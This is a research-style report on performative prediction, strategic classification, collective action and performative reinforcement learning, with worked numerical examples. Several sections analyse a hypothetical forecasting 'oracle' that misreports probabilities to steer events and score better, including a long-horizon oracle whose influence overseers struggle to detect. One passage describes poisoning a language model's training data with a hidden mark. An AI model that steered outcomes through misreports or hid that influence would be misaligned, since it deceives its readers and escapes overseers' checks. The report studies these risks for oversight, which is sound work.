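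Jagadeesan and colleagues propose instead that each person responds perfectly to a slightly wrong version of the classifier. These errors spread out the pile-up and make the overall response smooth. They also make the existence of stable classifiers more robust. Under the standard theory, there may be no stable classifier as soon as some people don't game at all. The lender can estimate the size of the errors and the costs by studying individuals, without deploying a classifier. This would suit an overseer, because it requires neither the oracle's help nor false forecasts. A bank regulator could ask depositors what forecast would make them withdraw their money, although they might not do what they say.

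Jagadeesan and colleagues also use a weaker assumption, that nobody spends more on changing their features than acceptance is worth. In the loan example, this means no applicant gains more than 2 points, however confused they are about the rule. An overseer who knows only this can therefore put an upper bound on the response.

People may also depart from the standard theory in systematic ways. In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) model applicants who weigh losses more heavily than gains, judge their chances against a rough personal benchmark, and overrate small probabilities. Some of them give up even when gaming would benefit them. In the loan example, a lender with a cut-off of 8 expects reliable borrowers between 6 and 8 to raise their scores. If they all give up, the lender rejects them even though they would have repaid, and they make up a fifth of all applicants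 if scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Other applicants change more than the standard theory predicts and get past a defence designed for smaller changes.

Across six data sets, classifiers designed for perfectly rational applicants lost 5.5 to 8.4 percentage points of accuracy when the simulated applicants had such biases. Lv and colleagues' classifier did much better, but the test favoured it because the simulations used much the same psychology as the classifier. Their method also needs each person's features before and after gaming to fit the biases. For a forecast, that would mean knowing what its readers did and what they would have done without it, which an overseer will seldom know.

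Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, accept that any estimate of the response will be wrong. They consider every response within a fixed distance of the estimate, measured by KL divergence (which measures how much two distributions differ), and choose the model with the lowest worst-case loss across these responses. If the true response is one of them, each model's true loss is at most its worst-case loss.

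An overseer can apply this limit to a report that the oracle chose. Suppose the overseer estimates that α is 0.4 in the linear example and allows a KL divergence of 0.02, so an estimated chance of 56% could be off by about ten points. The oracle's report of 0.80 then has an expected error of 0.232 under the estimate and at most about 0.289 within the allowance. The limit holds even if f jumps, because Xue and Sun don't restrict how the response at one report relates to the response at another. But the overseer needs evidence about f to tell whether the allowance is large enough.

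A report with a low worst-case loss also isn't necessarily honest. With these numbers, the report with the lowest worst-case loss is 0.5, because its error is 0.25 whatever happens. If the estimate is right, the event then has a 56% chance, so the robust forecaster's report is six points too low.

### Testing whether a forecast changes anything

Before estimating f, an overseer may want to know whether forecasts influence the outcome at all. *Actions Have Consequences* describes a test that needs no theory of how people respond. The experimenter assigns a prediction of "yes" or "no" to each case at random and compares how often the event happens in the two groups. Random assignment is essential because a good predictor predicts "yes" mainly in cases where the event was already likely. Without it, the event would happen more often after a "yes" even if the predictions had no effect.

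If the event has probability a after one prediction and b after the other, the number of cases needed in each group is roughly

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²].

For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, this gives about ten cases. But with ten cases the average result only just reaches significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time requires roughly twice as many cases.

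This can give an overseer an advantage over a system that is still learning to steer. In the linear example with α = 0.1, such a system would need millions of forecasts to learn that steering improves its score. The overseer only has to detect that reports affect the event, and can use the most extreme reports. Announcing 0 and 1 at random produces probabilities of 0.54 and 0.64, and N is about 190. The advantage disappears against a capable oracle, which already models f accurately.

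Small effects are still hard to detect. Gower-Winter and Krempl, who devised the test, applied it to data from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. Using the full data, they detected an effect of position on clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). With samples of 100,000 from the men's data, the test detected the effect only about half the time. It can also miss an effect that is positive for some people and negative for others. A difference between two predictions also does not reveal f at any other report, which matters most when f has a jump.

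### Acting at a threshold

Many institutions act only when a forecast crosses a threshold. Suppose a school offers a student extra help if the reported risk of dropping out is 0.4 or higher, and the help cuts the true risk from 0.5 to 0.1. Then f(p) is 0.5 for every report below 0.4 and 0.1 for every other report.

| Reported risk | True risk after the report | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
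| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.410 |
| 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.262 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.180 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.250 |

No report is correct once the school has acted on it. Retraining alternates forever between 0.5 and 0.1, because a report of 0.5 brings help that lowers the true risk to 0.1, and a report of 0.1 stops the help and returns the risk to 0.5. The retraining theorem doesn't apply, because its proof assumes that nearly equal reports produce nearly equal data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) recovers a form of stability by letting the learner choose at random among several models.

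A capable oracle has no difficulty with this response. It reports exactly 0.4, the lowest number that triggers help. Its expected error is then 0.18, and the reported risk is four times the true risk. An overseer could easily miss the oracle's influence because f is flat on both sides of the jump. A test comparing reports of 0.45 and 0.60 would find no effect, however many students it included, but a test comparing 0.39 and 0.40 would need only about 20 students in each group to detect one.

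In this case, the oracle's false report gets the student help. With other numbers, an oracle that pursues accuracy in the same way would deny help to a student who needs it. Suppose a student's risk of failing is 0.95, and the school steps in only at a reported risk of 0.9 or higher, which cuts the true risk to 0.5. Any report that brings help has an expected error of at least 0.41, because the student is then as likely to succeed as to fail. A report of 0.89 has an expected error of about 0.05, because the student gets no help and will almost certainly fail.

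The school could remove the jump in the first example by offering help at random, with a probability that rises steadily from 0 at a reported risk of 0.35 to 1 at 0.45. There is then an honest answer at 0.38. But f now falls by four points for each one-point rise in the report, so retraining from almost any starting point still ends up alternating between 0.5 and 0.1. The oracle reports about 0.43 when the true risk is about 0.17. To be sure that retraining converges, the school would have to spread the rise in probability over more than 40 points of reported risk. Chance would then decide whether many students with moderate reported risks get help.

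### Evidence from Wisconsin schools

Wisconsin ran a system of this kind, the Dropout Early Warning System, from 2012 to 2023. Each year, it estimated the probability that each student in grades 5 to 8 would finish high school on time. It labelled a student high-risk if this estimate plus a margin of about 0.03 was below 0.785. The state recommended that schools prioritise these students, so a label that led to effective help would make the student more likely to finish on time and the label more likely to be wrong.

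Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared students just above and just below the cut-off, who differed little except in their label. Among 1,888 students within 0.01 of the cut-off, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. The step from low to moderate risk had an estimated effect of 2.2 points, with an interval that also included zero. Farina and Perdomo cite Wisconsin as evidence of a jump in graduation at the cut-off, but the data don't support a conclusion that strong, because they are consistent with either a sizeable jump or none.

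The result may be weak partly because the software's sharp cutoff did not produce an equally sharp change in what schools did. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no set instructions for acting on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what help students received. So even the department that ran the system could not have known the response map in detail.

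The scores were also far too pessimistic. About 80% of white students with a score of about 0.35 graduated on time. The warnings' effect of about 5 points cannot explain this 45-point error. An overseer who judged the system's influence from its forecasting errors would have badly overestimated that influence.

Even if the label causes a jump for each student, the data for the whole state may change smoothly, because a slight change to the model moves only the few students near the cutoff across it, provided that the scores are well spread out. With a single forecast of an epidemic or a bank run, there are no separate predictions to average over. An overseer also can't count on this smoothness when an oracle sets each student's score separately, since the oracle could put any number of students exactly at the cutoff.

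### Distances between predictions and between answers

A response is smooth if similar predictors produce similar data, so the definition depends on what counts as similar. Two neural networks with very different weights can make the same predictions, and people usually respond to the predictions alone. Mofakhami and colleagues therefore compare models by the average squared difference between their predictions. They measure the change in the data by the χ² divergence, which squares the difference between the two probabilities of each outcome, divides by one of those probabilities, and sums the results.

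This is a stricter condition on the response than one based on the earth mover's distance, because the χ² divergence can be infinite when one predictor leads to data that would never occur under the other. Suppose perfectly informed loan applicants pile up at a cut-off of 7.5, and the lender raises it to 7.6. With scores spread evenly from 0 to 10, the earth mover's distance between the old and new data is only about 0.04, but the χ² divergence is infinite because nobody piled up at 7.6 before.

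Mofakhami and colleagues use an example with a more gradual response. A social network rejects a post with a probability that depends on the model's prediction, and users then revise their rejected posts. The researchers simulate each revision by randomly redrawing the post's easily changed features. A small change in the predictions changes only a few rejections, so the data shift only slightly. Their definition doesn't help with the school's threshold, where reports of 0.39 and 0.40 are nearly the same prediction but lead to risks of 50% and 10%.

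There is no obvious way to measure the distance between two free-text answers. Counting the words that differ doesn't work, since adding "not" to a forecast changes one word and could reverse the response, while a complete paraphrase might leave the response unchanged. A numerical representation of meaning would place paraphrases close together, but readers might still react very differently to two paraphrases if one contains an alarming word.

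One mathematical solution is to compare the probabilities that two versions of a model give to each possible answer. If the model picks its answer at random, the overall chance of the event is an average over the answers, so a small change in their probabilities always has a small effect. But this smoothness comes from the random choice, so an overseer can't learn from it how readers respond to any given answer. It also disappears if the model always gives its most probable answer, because a tiny change in the model can then replace one answer with a completely different one.

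Text can also invalidate an earlier measurement of f, because f(p) depends only on the number reported. If a persuasive explanation raises α from 0.1 to 0.4, an overseer who measured only the response to bare numbers would expect a report of 0.80 to produce a 62% chance of the event, but the true chance would be 68%.

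## The assumption that people do not look ahead

An accurate measurement of how people respond can still mislead if they know what the measurement is for. A shopper who expects a shop to base next week's price on this week's sales may refuse a price she would otherwise accept. The classical theory rules this out by assuming that people respond only to the model currently in use.

Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024) make this assumption in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, which studies a repeated version of the lender's game. The learner announces a classifier in each round, and a person's payoff depends only on that round's verdict and the cost of changing features, not on any later classifier.

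It is reasonable to assume that people do not look ahead if they appear only once. A student who applies to university once has no reason to care how her application affects next year's admissions rule. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) still relies on this assumption, and proves that a learner facing such people can match the best regret rate of ordinary online learning, in which nobody games the classifier. The assumption is harder to defend when the same people return, or when many people can act together.

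### People who return

Suppose a regular customer values an item at £8, and a seller trying to find the highest price she will pay asks for £5. Buying today would leave her £3 better off. But if she refuses, the seller will conclude that her limit is below £5 and may charge her less for months.

*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies learners who face people like this customer. The agent knows the learner's algorithm and values a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff now, with γ below 1. Its horizon is 1/(1 − γ) rounds, so γ = 0.9 gives a horizon of 10 rounds.

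Their remedy is for the learner to ignore the latest D rounds of behaviour, so that a misleading action today can't benefit the agent until D rounds have passed. When each round's payoff is between 0 and 1, everything the agent could gain after that is worth at most γᴰ/(1 − γ) today, and the agent will not give up more than this to mislead the learner. With γ = 0.9 and D = 70, the limit is about 0.006. The agent then behaves almost as if only the present mattered, and the learner needs an algorithm that tolerates small errors.

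For strategic classification, Haghtalab and colleagues start from the spam-filter model of Dong and colleagues, in which the algorithm's total Stackelberg regret grows like T^(3/4) over T rounds. They run D copies of the algorithm in rotation, so each copy waits D rounds between turns and plays T/D rounds in total. The copies' combined regret grows like D × (T/D)^(3/4), or D^(1/4) × T^(3/4). Average regret still goes to zero, but it takes about D times as many rounds to reach a given level.

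The delay has to be several times as long as the agent's horizon. A lender whose borrowers look ten months ahead would have to ignore the latest 70 months of data to get the limit above, and so would be very slow to notice a real change in who repays. The learner also has to know γ. Haghtalab and colleagues remove this requirement for pricing and for games between a defender and an attacker, but not for classification. The argument gives no protection against someone who values the future as much as the present.

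An overseer who wants to learn how people respond to forecasts could use the same method by promising not to act on their responses until much later, though this only helps if people believe the promise.

### People who respond to past classifiers

Some institutions hide their classifier to try to prevent gaming. People may then guess the current rule from earlier ones, as applicants do when a university publishes last year's cut-off. The standard assumption that people respond to the current model still fails in this case, although they are looking back instead of ahead.

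*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) assumes that people respond to a weighted average of past classifiers. Each classifier gets γ times the weight of the one after it, so γ now measures memory instead of patience. With γ = 0.9 and a long history, a new classifier takes seven rounds to make up more than half of the average. Until then, people respond mostly to rules that the institution has already dropped.

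In the worst case, hiding the classifier multiplies the number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), or by the largest number of different starting points from which people can reach the same features. The second factor arises because people who misjudge a hidden rule may change their features and still be rejected. When the rule is public, a rejected applicant has not changed their features, so the institution sees the true ones.

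Ahmadi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about classifiers that the learner picks at random. The learner's average regret can go to zero if it announces its pick before people respond, but may never do so if people know only the probabilities. Both results show that secrecy can backfire, but not that it usually does, because they describe worst cases in which an adversary chooses who arrives. Shao and colleagues also consider only learners that do not randomise.

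### Which side moves first

In the lender's game, the institution leads by publishing a classifier, and applicants follow. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that the order depends on which side adapts faster. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers do best to write messages that get past it. But if the filter retrains every couple of hours and spammers change their messages once a week, they do best to plan for the retrained filter rather than today's, which makes them the leaders.

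Zrnic and colleagues prove that learning can lead to either equilibrium. An institution that updates much more slowly than people can approach the Stackelberg equilibrium in which it leads, if its loss after people have responded is convex. An institution that updates much faster approaches the equilibrium in which people lead. The proofs assume that the gap in speed is very large and that people learn well enough for their average regret to go to zero.

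One of their examples, with numbers filled in, shows how much the order can matter. Suppose an outcome equals a feature x plus noise, where x has mean 0 and variance 1, and the institution predicts θx. People want high predictions and can each raise x by up to 2 without changing the outcome. If everyone raises x by μ, the model that fits the new data best has θ = 1/(1 + μ²), and people gain θμ.

| | People respond to the current model | People look ahead |
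|---|---|---|
| Increase in x (μ) | 2 | 1 |
| Fitted θ | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| People's gain | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Institution's extra loss (half the squared error) | 0.40 | 0.25 |

People who respond only to the current model raise x as far as they can, and the institution learns to give x little weight. People who look ahead hold back so that x keeps more of its weight, and both sides end up better off. An institution that kept retraining would converge to θ = 0.2 if people responded only to the current model and to θ = 0.5 if they looked ahead.

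The example depends on the model having no constant term. With one, the institution could subtract the common increase and would lose nothing in either case. Zrnic and colleagues also study a version with logistic regression, where only people with the unfavourable label can change their features. They prove that neither side does worse in this version when people lead, and in their simulations both sides often did better.

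The earlier calculations assumed that an oracle leads its readers, which holds if it publishes one forecast and leaves it in place. If it revises the forecast every few minutes, it may end up following them. Zrnic and colleagues describe ride-sharing drivers who log off together so that the pricing algorithm detects a shortage, and return once fares have risen. This tactic works because the algorithm responds quickly.

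### Acting together

A single driver who logs off has almost no effect on fares. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that changing one playlist has little effect on a music recommender, but many listeners can influence it by coordinating their changes. For most people, looking ahead is worthwhile only as part of a group.

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, ask how large such a group has to be. Suppose a share c of the people who supply a firm's training data form a collective. Each member adds the same kind of mark to their data, such as an invisible watermark in a video, and changes the label to one the collective wants. The collective succeeds to the extent that the trained classifier gives this label to anyone who later adds the mark. Let ξ be the share of ordinary data that already carries the mark. If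 the firm fits the best possible classifier to the data it receives, the success rate is at least

1 − ξ(1 − c)/c.

The classifier chooses the most common label for each set of features, so the collective fails only on marked features for which ordinary data outnumber its own. Ordinary data with the mark make up ξ(1 − c) of the total, so the collective's outnumbered data can make up at most the same share. Dividing by c, the collective's share of the data, gives its largest possible failure rate. If one ordinary item in 10,000 carries the mark, a collective of one person in 1,000 succeeds at least 90% of the time.

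Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues tested the idea on almost 30,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers. They trained a small language model to predict which of ten computing skills each person had. The simulated collective inserted a rare dash-like character every 20 words and changed the skill labels. It could reliably control the model's predictions with fewer than 125 (0.5%) of the 25,000 training résumés. When the collective could change only the text, it needed about 10% of the résumés that already had the target skill to get that skill onto the model's list of predictions, and even then the skill did not reliably reach the top.

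The collective needed fewer résumés when the model had learned its training data better, so a more capable learner is not automatically harder to manipulate. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) likewise finds that larger platforms may be more vulnerable.

This vulnerability depends on the firm taking its data at face value. A predictor that inferred why the mark was there could ignore it. False labels are also less effective against an oracle that is scored on real events, because the collective would have to change the events themselves, as the drivers do when they log off.

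A predictor's influence gives people a stronger motive to organise. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner consider a platform that promotes whatever its classifier favours. If promotion brings a seller an extra £100 and a collective of sellers has a success rate of at least one half, its members gain an average of at least £50 each, before any costs of organising. Doubling the value of promotion doubles that gain. People who ignore a minor forecaster may therefore start to look ahead once its forecasts matter more to them.

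Collectives also have trouble forming, because outsiders can share the benefits. Suppose each member gives up 0.1 to join, full success is worth 1, and outsiders get 80% of whatever the members get. Joining is then worthwhile only if the collective already succeeds at least half the time. Past that point everyone has a reason to join, but the first members must join when they would do better as outsiders. Rival groups may add to the difficulty. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) shows that the results depend on the groups' sizes and on how well their aims agree.

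### Readers who expect exaggeration

Readers of an oracle can also look ahead by asking why it chose its report. In the linear example with α = 0.4, the oracle announces 0.80 because readers who believe it will raise the event's chance to 68%. Readers who understand the scoring rule might discount the report. The model below, which is original to this report, illustrates that possibility.

The event has a baseline chance b, which only the oracle knows. The announced number affects the event only through what readers believe. If they believe the chance is m, the true probability becomes b + α(m − b), with α between 0 and 1. For credulous readers, m equals the report p, and setting b = 0.6 gives the earlier linear example. The readers in this model know α and know that the oracle minimises its expected squared error.

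1. Readers suppose that the oracle multiplies the baseline's distance from one half by some factor k. They recover b by dividing the report's distance from one half by k.
2. They also allow for their own effect on the event. Their belief is consistent only if m = b + α(m − b), which means that m = b.
3. The oracle takes this decoding as given. With s = p − ½, its expected error is ¼ − 2(1 − α)(b − ½)s + (1 − 2α/k)s². If k is greater than 2α, this is lowest at s = (1 − α)(b − ½)/(1 − 2α/k).
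4. The readers' supposition is correct only if this s equals k(b − ½). That requires k − 2α = 1 − α, so k = 1 + α, which is indeed greater than 2α.

The oracle therefore reports ½ + (1 + α)(b − ½). Readers decode the report correctly, and the event's probability stays at its baseline. The table shows the results for a baseline of 0.6.

| α | Report to credulous readers | True probability | Report to readers who decode | True probability |
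|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

The oracle still exaggerates, even though this no longer moves the event's chance away from its baseline. At α = 0.4, its expected error is 0.2416, higher than the 0.24 it would get by reporting 0.60 to readers who believed it. But if it reported 0.60 to readers who expect exaggeration, they would take the chance to be about 57%. The event's actual chance would then fall to about 59%, and the oracle's expected error would rise to 0.2423.

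This protection requires α and the scoring rule to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. The baseline must also not be too extreme. At α = 0.4 it has to lie between about 14% and 86%, because otherwise the formula gives a report below 0 or above 1. Even when these conditions hold, the calculation shows only that the oracle's strategy and the readers' decoding are consistent with each other, not that real readers would discover the right correction.

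Readers with partial knowledge are partly protected. Suppose α is 0.4 but readers think it is 0.2, and the oracle knows this. It reports 0.68, readers take this to mean 65%, and the event's chance rises to 62%. The result is the same if half the readers are credulous and the other half know everything, including how many readers are credulous. Both outcomes are much better than the 68% reached when everyone is credulous.

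If the oracle is honest but readers expect it to exaggerate, they discount its reports, which lowers the event's chance. With a baseline of 60% and α = 0.4, the only accurate report is then 58.4%.

### When several beliefs would come true

Readers in the linear model can correct the report because, once they know the baseline, only one belief about the event is consistent. In the bank-run example, three beliefs are consistent, namely a 10%, a 60% and a 90% chance of a run.

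Suppose the depositors know the response as well as the oracle does, so that its forecast reveals nothing new about the bank. The forecast can still affect what they expect of one another. If each depositor expects the others to treat any forecast above 60% as a signal to withdraw, a high forecast produces a 90% chance of a run and any other forecast produces a 10% chance. The oracle's best reports are 90% and 10%. Either would be correct, with an expected squared error of 0.09, so the score gives the oracle no reason to avoid the run. If a high forecast produced a 91% chance instead, the oracle would choose the high forecast because its expected error would be lower.

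Discounting the forecast does not help depositors here, because the forecast is accurate. A depositor may be certain that the oracle chose the higher forecast only because it would score better, but if the others are about to withdraw, she is still better off withdrawing first.

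## The assumption that each round stands alone

Lenders, schools and forecasters usually make predictions repeatedly. The classical theory assumes that people always respond to the same model in the same way, whatever happened in earlier rounds. It also judges a predictor on each round separately, so the predictor cannot gain by accepting a worse score today for a better one later.

How long a population remembers forecasts is separate from how far ahead the predictor optimizes. People may remember last year's forecasts even if the predictor optimizes only for today's score. Optimizing for next year's score gains the predictor nothing if people forget each forecast immediately.

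### Populations that adjust slowly

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the data depend on the previous round's data as well as on the current model. One of their examples uses the update

D_t = (1 − a)D_{t−1} + aD(θ_t).

Here D_t is the distribution of data in round t, and a is the share of the population that adjusts to the new model in that round. Everyone else keeps responding to earlier models. If a is 1, the classical theory applies.

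A public forecast can work in the same way. Suppose public belief about a recurring event moves a tenth of the way towards each new report, and the event has probability 0.6 + 0.6(m − 0.6) when belief is m. Raising one report by 10 points raises belief by 1 point and the event's probability by 0.6 points, so the report's influence in one round is only 0.06. But if the forecaster keeps repeating the same report, belief converges to it and the influence grows towards 0.6.

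Brown and colleagues prove that retraining converges if ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1. As before, β is the loss's smoothness and γ its strong convexity, but ε now limits how strongly the new data respond to the old data as well as to the model. With squared error, β equals γ, so ε must be below ½, whereas the classical theorem only requires it to be below 1. In their example of failure, the outcome equals 1 + ε × (the previous outcome) + ε × (the model). Each refit sets the model equal to the last outcome, so the gap between successive models is multiplied by 2ε every round. At ε = 0.6, the gap grows by 20% a round, but without the previous-outcome term it would shrink by 40%.

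The slow forecast also fails this condition, because nine tenths of the old behaviour carries over, which makes ε 0.9. Yet retraining still converges to 0.6, and the gap to that value shrinks by 4% a round. Under the update above, the gap always shrinks by at least a fraction a(1 − ρ) each round, where ρ describes the response once everyone has adjusted, so any ρ below 1 is enough for convergence. This kind of memory only slows retraining, so that halving the gap takes 17 rounds instead of the two it would take if belief adjusted at once.

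An institution can instead keep each model until the data settle, then refit. Brown and colleagues compared the two methods in the credit-scoring simulation, using three groups of applicants who learned about new classifiers at different speeds. Waiting generally took fewer refits but more rounds. With a moderately strong response, the best-informed group received about 2% more favourable predictions than the worst-informed group over the first ten rounds with either method.

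The data can also change between two deployments of the same model because of outside events. *Partially Performative Prediction* models this by letting part of the data drift regardless of the model. Suppose an event happens at exactly the forecast rate in 60% of cases, and at a rate b set by outside conditions in the rest. If b stays at 0.6, this is the linear example with α = 0.6. If b rises by one point a round, the stable report rises with it, and retraining ends up 2.5 points behind the stable report. More generally, the paper proves that the total extra loss from this lag is at most proportional to the initial gap plus the total distance the stable model moves.

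An overseer can have trouble telling drift from slow influence. If an event becomes more common while an oracle keeps reporting high probabilities, the oracle may be causing the rise or correctly predicting it. Comparing separate populations that receive different reports over many rounds would help, but a single national forecast doesn't allow this comparison.

### Applicants who build up skills

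Earlier rounds can also affect people's abilities in later ones. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) models a person who takes a series of increasingly difficult tests. Passing moves the person up to a level with a larger reward, and failing moves them down. When the classifier is unsure, it makes no decision and the person stays at the same level. People can raise their scores by improving their real skill or by gaming the test, and gaming takes less effort per point. But skill partly carries over to the next round, while the benefit of gaming disappears.

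Suppose a person with no skill needs a score of 10 in every round and keeps 90% of any skill from one round to the next. Each point takes 3 units of effort to gain through improvement and 1 through gaming. Improvement takes 30 units in the first round and 3 in each later round, to replace the skill that fades. Gaming takes 10 units every round. Someone who considers only the present round will always game, but improvement takes less total effort over four or more rounds.

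Huang and colleagues show that an institution can make honesty more rewarding than gaming in the long run by raising the thresholds in suitably small steps. They mainly compare people who never game with people who never improve, and both groups choose their effort one round at a time. The result still shows that measuring only one round can mislead, since it would show only that gaming takes less effort.

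### The patient oracle

The slow forecast gives a capable oracle a similar choice between present and future losses. Suppose first that developers score the oracle one round at a time and it optimizes only its current score. It exaggerates slightly because its influence within the round is 0.06. Each exaggeration also raises the belief from which the next round starts. The reports settle at about 0.618, and the event then happens about 61.1% of the time. If earlier rounds did not affect later ones and the influence were still 0.06, the oracle would report about 0.607 whether or not it took future scores into account.

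A patient oracle compares reports by their long-run loss, as Brown and colleagues do when they define the optimal model in a world with memory. Once belief has adjusted to a constant report, the outcome responds to that report as in the linear example with α = 0.6, so the best constant report is again 1. The event then happens 84% of the time, and the expected squared error is 0.16, compared with 0.238 for the one-round oracle and 0.24 for honest reports of 0.60.

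Intermediate degrees of patience are possible as well. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, solve a general model of a forecaster with slow, linear influence, which includes this example. Let δ be the discount factor, so that the oracle values a reduction in the next round's error at δ times the same reduction now. Raising one report by a unit raises the event's probability by 0.06 in that round, by 0.06 × 0.9 in the next, and so on. Discounted and added up, the influence is

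0.06 / (1 − 0.9δ).

When the report settles at a value between 0 and 1, the misreport equals the discounted total times the report's distance from one half. Oesterheld and colleagues found the same trade-off for a single forecast, with the slope in place of the discounted total.

| Discount factor δ | Horizon, 1/(1 − δ) rounds | Settled report | True probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
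| 0 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.238 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.235 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.223 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.167 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.160 |

A horizon of about ten rounds is therefore enough to produce nearly the full exaggeration. An overseer who had measured only the one-round influence would not expect this. The earlier limit on misreporting is for an oracle that cares only about the current score. With a slope of 0.06, that limit is three percentage points, but the patient oracle's report is off by 16 percentage points.

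The one-round influence is hard to detect. Starting from a belief of 0.6, the event has a 56.4% chance after a single report of 0 and a 62.4% chance after a single report of 1. An overseer running a randomised test would need about 515 cases in each group to detect this difference, by the earlier formula. To see 90% of the long-run influence, the overseer would have to hold a report fixed for 22 rounds.

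Steering also makes the oracle less accurate at first. If it announces 1 from the start, its expected error is 0.376 in the first round and is higher than an honest forecaster's in each of the first ten rounds. Its total error falls below the honest forecaster's only in round 26. Suppose a developer gives each of two versions its own audience and keeps the one with the better record. On average, a 20-round trial would favour the honest version and a 30-round trial the exaggerating one. Selection over a long trial can therefore favour behaviour that helps only in later rounds, even if each version is trained to look only one round ahead, much as selection did in the hidden-incentives experiments.

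An oracle with a long horizon may misreport even when it cannot influence the event it is forecasting. Tsoy and colleagues study forecasts that the developer scores before people have had time to react. If there is only one question, the oracle does best by reporting honestly. Suppose instead that there are two. The first event has a 60% chance whatever the oracle reports, and after a first report of p the second has probability 0.6 + 0.6(p − 0.6). An oracle that minimises the sum of its two errors reports about 69% for the first event, which raises the chance of the second to about 66%. It then reports the second probability honestly, because there is no later event to influence.

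### Reinforcement learning in an environment that responds

Reinforcement learning trains systems to earn reward over many steps. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, in which a system observes a state and takes an action. The state and action together determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Perdomo and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can count as performative prediction, because the policy affects which states appear in the data.

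In *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022), the deployed policy can change both the rewards and the transition probabilities. For example, pedestrians may behave differently once self-driving cars are on the road. "Stable" and "optimal" mean the same for policies as for models, with reward in place of loss.

In an example with one state and two actions, a policy chooses A with probability θ and B otherwise. The reward is ½ − εθ for A and ½ + εθ for B. Always choosing B is stable and earns ½ per step. Choosing A a quarter of the time makes B more rewarding and raises the average to ½ + ε/8, but this policy is not stable, because a learner that treated the resulting rewards as fixed would switch entirely to B.

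Mandal and colleagues prove that a stable policy exists if the rewards and transitions change in proportion to the policy's behaviour or less. For retraining to converge, they also add a quadratic penalty, which discourages the policy from concentrating on a few states and actions. With S states, the penalty's weight must exceed

12 S^{3/2} (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − δ)⁴,

where ε_r and ε_p are the sensitivities of the rewards and the transitions. For ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and sensitivities of 0.01, this is about two million. If each step earns at most 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so a policy trained with this penalty would hardly pursue reward at all. The requirement is probably far stricter than necessary. In a simulated grid world with a penalty weight of 1, retraining failed when the other agents responded very sharply, but it converged when they responded more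 smoothly. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) extends the approach to environments that also depend on their own previous state.

A stable policy may still steer people. The slow forecast is a decision process in which public belief is the state and the report is the action. Belief follows the same rule under every policy, so deploying a new policy does not change the environment in the sense that Mandal and colleagues use. With a horizon of 20 rounds, the best policy raises belief to 1 and holds it there. This policy is stable because it remains the best one after it is deployed, even though its settled report is wrong by 16 points. Retraining optimises the policy for fixed environment rules, but it takes into account how the policy affects anything the modeller includes in the state. Whether stability rules out steering thus depends on whether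 the modeller puts people's reactions in the state or in the environment's rules.

Randomising also achieves less when a learner plans over several steps. In ordinary performative prediction, choosing at random among several models can give a form of stability even when the response to the model is discontinuous. Mandal (2026) proves in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* that this can fail when the transitions respond to the policy. In a simplified version of the counterexample, the learner must pass through two pairs of doors in a row. The safe door is on the same side both times, and the wrong door ends the run. After seeing which policy the learner has drawn, the environment makes safe whichever side gives that policy the lower chance of survival.

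Tossing a coin at each pair of doors gives a one-in-four chance of survival, and no policy does better. But the safe side must be the left in at least half of the runs or the right in at least half, so either "always left" or "always right" would have led to survival in at least half of the runs that actually occurred. Every mixture of policies therefore leaves a large apparent gain from switching. With only one pair of doors, tossing a coin gives an even chance of survival, and the apparent gain disappears.

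Mandal proves that a learner can still reach a weaker "local" stability without any assumption about the response. Roughly, small changes to the policies would not help, but a large change might. The learner can also come close to full stability if deployment can shift the transition probabilities only within a narrow range. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is guaranteed to come within 900 times the size of that range. Since the total reward is at most 10, the guarantee is informative only if the range is below about 0.011.

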